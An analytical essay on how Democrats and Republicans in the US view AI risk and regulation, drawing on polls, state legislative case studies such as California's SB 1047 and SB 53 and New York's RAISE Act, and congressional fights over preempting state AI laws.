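Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Since 2021, the non-partisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Among Republicans, it fell from about 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, which narrowed the gap between the parties from about 13 points to 1.

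Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found a similarly small gap in October 2025, when 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society.

Larger gaps appear in polls from autumn 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll for The Economist, reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In October, 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

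These results don't establish that the parties moved apart in between, because the pollsters asked different questions. Pew's answer "more concerned than excited" covers everyone from the slightly uneasy to the terrified. If Democrats were more often terrified and Republicans more often slightly uneasy, YouGov's question would show the difference but Pew's would not.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked the question closest to Pew's. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in the institute's June 2026 poll. Pew had found a gap of 1 point a year earlier, but chance could easily account for the difference between that and the institute's 9 points.

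The margin of error that a pollster advertises applies to the whole sample, and the margins for each party are larger. A May 2026 poll of 1,117 adults by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, had a margin of 3.8 points overall, 5.8 for Democrats and 5.9 for Republicans. The margin for the gap between the parties combines the last two:

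√(5.8² + 5.9²) ≈ 8.3 points

The change in the party gap between two ordinary polls has a margin of error of about 12 points, because it includes the error from both. One such poll can't distinguish a 5-point gap from no gap, and two can't reliably detect growth from 5 points to 15. Pew's 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents, so its figures are considerably more precise, and the 14-point shift since 2023 is probably real.

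### Support for regulation

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI, but the gap between them varies from poll to poll. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. When Navigator Research asked in October whether people wanted more regulation, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said they did, a gap of 13 points. The gap was 5 points when the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing the standards.

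The wording probably explains much of this. People who are asked whether the government has done too little are judging its record, and a Republican who would like stricter rules may not want to criticize a Republican administration. The institute's question instead described a rule requiring companies to prevent their models from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. Only 8% of voters chose the alternative, which left users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. Differences in the polls' dates and recruitment methods may also have contributed.

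The institute describes partisan differences on AI as negligible. Democrats were 5 points more likely than Republicans to want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (88% to 83%) and 1 point more likely to say that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Republicans were more likely to support government action on several security measures. For example, 72% supported export controls on AI, compared with 61% of Democrats. Age mattered more than party, with 41% of voters under 35 more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over.

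"Negligible" is too strong. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans in the sample, so the 5-point gap on the off switch has a margin of error of about 7 points. The true gap could be zero or more than 10 points. Results also changed with small differences in the question. The institute's report gives 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans as supporting a formal review process before release, which suggests complete agreement. But for another of the institute's questions about formal review, Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* gives 76% and 64%, a 12-point gap.

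The evidence that a majority supports federal oversight of AI is much stronger than the evidence that Democrats and Republicans support it equally. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found between 59% and 78% in favour. Only 16% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans favoured preemption, which would bar states from regulating AI. The most popular choice in each party was to let states act until Congress passes a law.

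### Pace, China and trade-offs

Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that the concern was bipartisan. About eight in ten respondents also thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fox News found earlier in the year that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think the use of AI was moving too quickly.

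Questions about China are more divisive. Trump has opposed slowing AI development, arguing that it would help China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it very or extremely important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. In a Politico poll from September, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind to reduce that risk. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead.

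A broad question about AI safety can produce agreement because respondents don't have to weigh safety against other goals. Suppose everyone in two parties rates the importance of AI safety at 7 out of 10, but a quarter of Party A and half of Party B rate beating China higher than that. Everyone will say yes if asked whether safety matters, but only 75% of Party A and 50% of Party B will choose safety if asked which matters more. The parties differ by 25 points on the second question even though they rate safety equally.

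People can also interpret broad poll questions in different ways. A parent worried about chatbots and a truck driver worried about self-driving trucks can both say that AI is moving too fast, but disagree about what a bill should include.

But many trade-offs between AI safety and speed don't divide the parties much. In a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, according to the one-page summary *Trump and AI*. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Majorities of every group agreed, although Democrats were more cautious than Republicans (Balara, 2025). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority of voters favored stricter rules even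 if the country might lose its lead.

A trade-off therefore seems to divide the parties mainly when one of them cares more about what would be lost. "Innovation" is too vague to have that effect. The Fox question mentioned China, but developing AI carefully doesn't necessarily mean losing to China. A May 2026 Politico poll stated the trade-off directly, asking people to choose between making AI safe even if China moved faster and beating China even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identified with the MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety (*Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*, 2026). Even a campaign against safety rules that focused on China might not unite Republicans.

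### Companies, data centres and the president

The parties have moved apart in their views of some AI companies. In the Harris Poll's annual company rankings for Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By May 2026 the difference was 12 points. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, but for Anthropic it was only 1 point in 2026. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

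Trust in AI companies in general followed a similar path. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figures were 53% for Republicans and 65% for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Few people seem to be reacting to AI executives themselves, apart from famous ones such as Elon Musk. In October 2026, 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with OpenAI's Sam Altman and 83% with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026).

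Data centres are unpopular in both parties, but more so among Democrats. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed new ones nearby. By September, Republicans opposed a local data centre by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest MAGA supporters opposed one by 42% to 25%, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Some of this opposition may depend on what rules apply. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between a ban on local data centres and centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. Only 38% did when the alternative included safety standards and job protections.

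Questions about Trump produce by far the widest gaps. In *Trump and AI* (2026), 86% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans disapproved of his handling of AI policy. But only 40% of Republicans approved of it and 42% weren't sure, while 77% approved of his performance as president.

The table brings these results together. In the two rows on company reputation, the gap is a difference in score.

| Question | Pollster or sponsor | Date and sample | Dem. | Rep. | Gap |
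|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, reported by Anderson and Bishop | June 2025, 5,023 adults | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, University of Wisconsin | Oct. 2025, 2,519 adults | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Wants a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, advocacy group | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 88% | 83% | 5 |
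| Mandatory standards over no regulation | AI Policy Institute, advocacy group | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Safety over innovation | *Trump and AI* | Sept. 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies | Pew Research Center | Feb. 2026, US adults | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Wants more regulation | Navigator Research, progressive | Oct. 2026, Americans | 74% | 61% | 13 |
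| Very important for the US to lead | Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| AI risks very serious | YouGov for The Economist | Sept. 2026, Americans | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, University of Pennsylvania | Feb.–Mar. 2026, 1,330 citizens | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Disapproves of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI* | Sept. 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 86% | 18% | 68 |
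| OpenAI's reputation | Harris Poll for Axios | May 2026 | – | – | 12 |
| Anthropic's reputation | Harris Poll for Axios | May 2026 | – | – | 1 |

The party gap is smallest on questions about specific safeguards and general worry, and largest on questions about the president. It mostly falls in between when people judge the government or compare the country with its rivals. The YouGov result is an exception because it shows a wide gap on the danger itself, even though the question mentioned no politician. If other pollsters find the same, it will be harder to argue that Democrats and Republicans agree about the risks and disagree only about who should handle them.

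### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Two polls in September 2026 seemed to show different parties ahead on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll published on 15 September, Republicans led Democrats by 42% to 40% on which party voters trusted more to handle AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Democrats had a "significant advantage" on the issue in a poll conducted between 16 and 20 September, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.

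Public opinion need not have changed in those few days. The 2-point Republican lead was within the margin of error, so the first poll really showed a tie. Pollsters also ask the question in different ways, and the results vary a lot:

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
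| Quinnipiac, September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator, October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

The last column includes people who chose neither party, saw no difference or had no opinion. In the NBC poll (Smith, 2026), 33% said neither party and 24% said the parties were about the same. Almost everyone in the Fox News (2026) poll chose a party, and 84% of Republicans chose their own. People who don't think either party is good on AI can still name one if a pollster presses them, usually the one they already support.

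A party's lead on AI may also reflect its general popularity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found Democrats 13 points ahead on AI, but also 12 points ahead in the race for the House. They led by 24 points on health care. In the Times/Siena poll, by contrast, AI was the only issue on which Democrats trailed, while they led by 7 points on the economy and immigration. If Democrats owned AI as an issue, their lead on it should be much larger than their overall lead, and it should appear in most polls.

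So far, polls suggest that AI divides the parties less than other issues do. Navigator Research found in October that 44% of Americans trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Annenberg had found something similar in early 2026, when it asked whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey, and 22% in each party thought the two would have done about equally well.

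Both parties have a growing reason to compete over AI as an issue. The share of Americans who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. That is about level with crime and taxes but far behind the cost of living, at 61%. It could therefore be a while before either party owns the issue. The parties might compete by offering similar protections, as they did on clean air in 1970, or by taking opposite sides.

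### Sorting people by what they think AI will do

Most polls report one question at a time, which can hide groups of people who give the same set of answers. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues looked for such groups among 6,056 Americans and Canadians. Their questions about who would gain and lose from AI covered prices, product quality and whether AI would help workers or replace them.

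They applied latent class analysis to the answers, which assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, or classes, each with its own typical answers. A computer finds the class sizes, and the probability of each answer within each class, that make the observed responses most likely. It then estimates how likely each person is to belong to each class.

Suppose, for example, that 40% of people belong to a fearful class and 60% to a hopeful one. In the fearful class, 90% expect AI to replace workers and 80% expect it to harm consumers. In the hopeful class, the figures are 30% and 20%. The method usually assumes that answers are independent within a class, so the probabilities can be multiplied:

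- A random person is fearful and expects both harms with probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288.
- A random person is hopeful and expects both harms with probability 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036.

Someone who expects both harms therefore has about an 89% chance of belonging to the fearful class, since 0.288 ÷ (0.288 + 0.036) ≈ 0.89. In a real study, the computer has to estimate all these figures at once from many more questions.

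*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Borwein and colleagues found four classes of opinion on AI. One class strongly supported AI and tended to expect it to assist workers and give consumers lower prices and better products. Another saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. People who saw a threat preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses, while the optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers to adapt. These beliefs lined up with existing party divisions, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit them.

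This fits with Pew's finding of equal concern, since the parties can be equally worried and still differ over who will be hurt and what the government should do. But latent class analysis can divide people into classes even when their opinions form a smooth range, so the four classes may not be four real camps. Also, the questions were about the economy, and a person's views on retraining may not predict their views on testing frontier models very well.

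### What a trend can prove

AI improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, and in January 2025 the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Any change in opinion over that period could be due to either. The clearest example is Pew's question about confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively:

| Little or no confidence in the government | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
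|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| February 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |

The difference between the parties moved by 29 points between the two surveys. Two more years of AI progress and the change of president both happened in that interval, so the surveys can't separate their effects. AI progress may have contributed nothing, or it may have contributed 20 points, and surveying more people at the same two times wouldn't settle which.

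Other results suggest that the change of president had a large effect. On Pew's question about confidence in companies, the party gap moved by only 13 points over the same period. If AI progress affected both questions equally, the other 16 points of the 29-point shift on government must have come from something specific to government, most obviously its change of leadership. Even the 13 points may partly reflect the presidency, since several technology executives had allied themselves with Trump. In March 2025, soon after he took office, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States to do so.

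The longer series on concern also suggests that time alone was not driving the parties apart, though three surveys are weak evidence. Democratic concern rose by 15 points between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, both taken while Joe Biden was president. Republican concern must have risen by a similar amount, because the 2021 figures of 37% nationally and 31% among Democrats put Republicans in the low forties. The gap therefore barely changed, even though ChatGPT appeared during this period. It closed between 2023 and 2025, when the presidency changed hands.

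The company rankings support the same conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling rapidly improving models by 2026, but only OpenAI had a wide partisan gap, so the passage of time can't explain the difference. Anthropic's public dispute with the administration might explain it, although the companies also differ in how well known they are and in what they sell.

Opinion can also swing too much from month to month for two polls to show a trend. Republicans' net favourability towards AI, the share with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one, was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in October. The first two figures alone would suggest that support had collapsed, but the third is almost the same as the first. The October poll came a few weeks after Trump held an AI summit and said that companies should regulate themselves, so Republicans may have been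 following his lead. But if each poll included about 400 Republicans, chance alone could produce a swing of up to about 16 points.

Navigator's October poll ended on the 5th, so it can't show whether the last month of the midterm campaign or the election result changed anything. A better test would come if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028. If party control explains most of the recent changes, Republicans should again become the party with less confidence in the government to regulate AI. If the passage of time explains them, Democrats should remain less confident even under their own president.

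## How state legislatures have handled AI since 2019

People who tell pollsters they want AI regulated may still disagree about specific bills. State legislators have had to vote on such bills for several years, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law and states have written most of the country's AI rules.

The closest study of how the parties behaved is *How new issues become polarized* (2026), by the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. They also went through the votes, testimony and speeches behind AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. These are some of their survey results:

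| State legislators who said that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| They would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Self-driving vehicles bring more risk than benefit | 28% | 31% |
| Police use of AI brings more risk than benefit | 51% | 18% |
| Autonomous weapons bring more risk than benefit | 65% | 29% |
| They prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |

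About two thirds of the legislators preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no clear difference between the parties. But Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving the government more staff and expertise in AI. This is a problem for the view that gradual progress makes governance easier, because that view relies on agencies that can test new models and adapt as the technology changes.

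The sample contains only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error for a gap between them is around 18 points. The large gaps in the table are probably real, but the small ones don't prove that the parties agreed. Legislators who answer an email about AI may also be unusually interested in it, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

### Four ways to split the parties

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff identify four factors that can divide the parties over an AI bill: the problem it is meant to solve, the policy tool it uses, the groups that lobby for and against it, and its policy area.

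Idaho's HB 118 gained support after its sponsor narrowed it from bias to transparency. The 2019 bill dealt with software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial, and it originally required proof that such tools were free of bias. One committee member denied that the tools considered race or nationality, and a defence lawyers' representative testified that the existing bail system was more seriously unfair. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then stopped talking about bias and argued that the public should at least be able to see how the software worked. The bill had only narrowly got out of committee, but the Republican-dominated legislature passed the narrower version unanimously.

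In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed to require employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. It carried no fee or means of enforcement, and a Republican legislator defended it as a modest first step, but a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. The move from notice and consent to state reporting may not have been the only reason, since the amendment also raised the issue of racial bias.

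Two Colorado bills differed mainly in who took part in the debate. A 2021 bill required insurers to test their pricing algorithms for discrimination. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for radical changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 the legislature considered pausing new purchases of facial recognition systems by police and schools. Six academics supported the pause, and the only two opponents who testified represented the security industry and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. The police chiefs' association also wanted a pause. Several Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

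The fourth trigger is the policy area. Insurance, policing and education are each what political scientists call a policy subsystem, with its own committees, lobbyists and long-running arguments. AI touches so many areas that a bill's sponsor can often choose among them, which Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff call "subsystem shopping". The sponsors of Colorado's facial recognition bill kept it from becoming another fight about crime by covering schools as well as police. In Idaho, a civil liberties lawyer told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions. Legislators who had been hostile to Idaho's bill became interested, because the example turned a dispute over bail into a question about how the government uses software.

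Four cases can't show how much each trigger matters. The two Colorado bills differed in subject, in lobbyists and in whether they restricted businesses or the government, and any of these differences could explain the Republican votes. The study also covered only bills that became law, so it would exclude any AI bill that party conflict killed in committee.

### Why the early agreement held, and why it narrowed

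Before 2022, legislators had few party cues to follow on AI, and no party was closely identified with the issue. The companies that made AI products often lobbied badly or not at all, while some established industries wanted regulation because AI threatened their business. In Idaho, for example, the trade association for bail insurers helped draft a bill regulating the software courts use in bail decisions, and testified for it. Bail insurers lose customers when courts use such software to release people without bail.

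Some of the agreement was also shallower than the votes suggested. A Republican could support requiring employers to tell job applicants about their use of AI in hiring because the rule cost little and implied that using AI was acceptable, while a Democrat could support it as a first step towards a tougher rule. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff call this a "pseudo-consensus" and expect it to break down when legislators consider the tougher rule.

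They argue that agreement has since become harder because AI has become tied to issues that already divide the parties, AI developers have learned to lobby, and proposals have moved from disclosure to stronger requirements. But their survey and case studies end in 2022. For the later period they rely on other people's polls and on events in national politics, so this argument is less well supported than their account of the early agreement.

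Bipartisan support could have narrowed because time passed or because the rules became stronger. If time was the cause, a mild bill that passed easily in 2019 would fail today, and legislators should hurry. If stronger rules were the cause, the mild bill would still pass, and the tough one might have split the parties in 2019 too. The Illinois case doesn't show which explanation is right, because the later bill was also the stronger one. Colorado's facial recognition law is evidence against a simple version of either explanation. It came a year after the insurance law and imposed an outright pause, yet it attracted more Republican support.

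A survey of local officials also counts against the idea that time alone divides the parties. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports responses from about 500 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. Joe Biden was president during both surveys, so a change of party in the White House can't explain this shift, though it might explain shifts in many polls since 2024.

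Democrats had less room to rise, which explains only part of the difference. The odds that a Republican official supported regulation rose by a factor of about 2.8, compared with 1.75 for a Democrat. A year of rapid, highly visible AI progress had apparently brought the parties closer on whether to regulate, but they remained further apart on how. Democrats were more supportive of most of the specific policies in the survey, including a requirement that AI systems be safe, robust and fair, even though the two parties expected fairly similar harms.

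State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills from 2019 to 2022. According to Hatz and colleagues, they introduced 191 in 2023 alone, of which 14 became law. Most dealt with particular uses of AI, such as political deepfakes. The first serious attempt to regulate frontier models came in California in 2024.

### California's two attempts

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Before training a model, developers would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the bill also called for outside testing and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. An early version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation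 for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have created a new state body to oversee model development.

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. Technology companies and investors campaigned against it over the summer, and in August Wiener dropped the planned regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The Assembly then passed it 48–16, with two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voting in favor. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Senate's final vote was 30–9.

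Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine in three months, even though the bill was getting weaker. The lobbying campaign might explain the increase. But the shift was smaller than those totals suggest, because seven senators did not vote in May and only one did not vote in August. The bill lost just two supporters, and most of the new opponents had probably been unenthusiastic all along.

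California Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, then vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, SB 1047. He agreed in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do. He convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote much of it into a second bill, SB 53.

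SB 53 comes close to a natural experiment on the effect of stronger rules. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that the bill began with only two parts, a plan for a public computing cluster and protection for AI company employees who report dangers. No organization had registered opposition when its first committee considered it. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025, with all ten Republican senators voting in favor, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

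After the experts reported, Wiener added requirements for developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When the bill returned to the Senate in September, it passed 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Only three senators had missed the vote in May, so at least five of the eight opponents must have supported the earlier version. The Assembly passed it 59–7, with four Republicans in favour: Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez. At least nine of the other 16 Assembly Republicans didn't vote. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Wiener's office called the vote bipartisan, which is accurate but overstates Republican support.

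The senators, the sponsor and the governor had stayed the same, and less than four months had passed. The new duties are the most obvious reason for the lost votes. National politics may have contributed, since Congress was debating that summer whether to override state AI laws. Either way, a bill can lose its bipartisan support within one session.

The September version was itself a compromise. An earlier draft had required developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030 and to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final law drops the audits and requires developers to describe only how they approach matters such as national and industry standards. But Wiener added a requirement for large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The earlier draft had sent incident reports to the attorney general, while the final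 law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services. Whatever the reason for that change, an office that prepares for earthquakes and wildfires is a less partisan place for the reports than one that sues companies.

An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The failed bill led to a study and the study led to a law, which supports part of the argument that time helps. But the law requires companies to explain their precautions while leaving them largely free to choose them.

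### New York, Illinois and the Republican attempts

The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The Assembly approved it 119–22 and the Senate 58–1, so most Republican senators must have voted for it. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December only after legislative leaders agreed to drop the prohibition, cut the fines and bring most of the text into line with California's law.

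Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's law defines a catastrophe as harm to 50 or more people or $1 billion in damage, and its heaviest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million (MultiState, 2025).

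| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

Requirements have become somewhat stricter from one state to the next. In 2026, Illinois enacted the audit requirement that Wiener had to give up the year before. Gradual progress is supposed to help by letting each legislature build on the last in this way, though that doesn't always happen. Virginia also considered a system for licensing independent auditors in 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the bill it enacted only orders a study of the idea.

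Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states with frontier AI laws, so these laws are weak evidence of what a divided government could pass. Republicans had too few seats to stop any of the bills. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 and another weakened the RAISE Act, and both had reason to worry about driving away a valuable industry. This record doesn't fit the usual picture of polarization, in which one party proposes safety rules and the other blocks them.

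Republicans have proposed AI rules of their own, and other Republicans have stopped them. In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286 in 2026, which would have made frontier developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House told Utah legislators that it opposed the bill, and it died. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis pushed for an AI "bill of rights" that dealt more with chatbots and children than with frontier models. The state Senate passed a version, but the House didn't take it up before the regular session ended.

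Republicans hold large majorities in both legislatures and could have passed either bill without Democratic votes, so the two failures are poor evidence that Democrats and Republicans have taken opposite sides on AI safety. They suggest that a president's opposition can matter more than the problem, tool and policy area a sponsor chooses, at least in states that the president's party controls.

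## Congress, the White House and the 2026 elections

Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026, so they largely decided which AI bills came to a vote. AI progressed rapidly and very visibly during those two years, but very little AI legislation became law. As of August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, showed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them.

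Congress may have failed to pass a law on frontier models because the parties disagreed with each other, because each party was divided internally, or because nobody made time for a vote. Gradual progress gives a divided party time to settle on a position and busy leaders time to schedule a vote, but a conflict between the parties tends to harden over the years.

### The fight over state laws

The biggest congressional fight over AI in 2025 was about whether to preempt state AI laws, and it was mostly among Republicans. The House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, supporters cut the ban to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup (2025).

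Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, then worked out a version of the ban that exempted laws on matters such as children's online safety. Blackburn backed out of the deal and joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 in July 2025, as Caitlin Andrews reported for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, celebrated the result as a way to "take on big tech".

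Republicans had 53 senators, so at least 52 of them voted to remove the ban. But they agreed less than the vote suggests. Cruz and others had been trying to save a version of the ban during the same session. Once the deal collapsed, they had little reason to vote to keep the ban, and at most one of them did. The vote is good evidence that the ban had too little support to pass, but it doesn't show that 99 senators opposed preemption in principle, let alone that they would have voted for federal safety rules.

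Trump tried again that autumn, urging Congress to put a single federal standard in the annual defence bill and arguing that a patchwork of state rules would help China catch up. Republicans dropped the idea after objections from inside and outside their party, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (2025). On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order, with Cruz beside him (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered too burdensome.

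A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and New York, Illinois and California all enacted further AI safety laws over the next ten months. But federal agencies can make state laws riskier to follow. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission suggested that a company could face federal liability for complying with Colorado's law against AI discrimination, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

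Republican majorities had therefore twice failed to pass a ban that the White House supported. The party was divided, which left the country with an executive order instead of a law.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Some members of Congress from both parties wanted federal rules for frontier models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for the most advanced systems and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a system without taking part. But Senator Ted Cruz put forward a plan that month that *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) described as part of a renewed focus on deregulation.

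In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that combined federal AI rules with a three-year block on state laws. A safety group complained that it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But the two sides had moved closer. In about a year, the proposed block had shrunk from ten years to five to three, and its supporters had begun offering federal rules in return.

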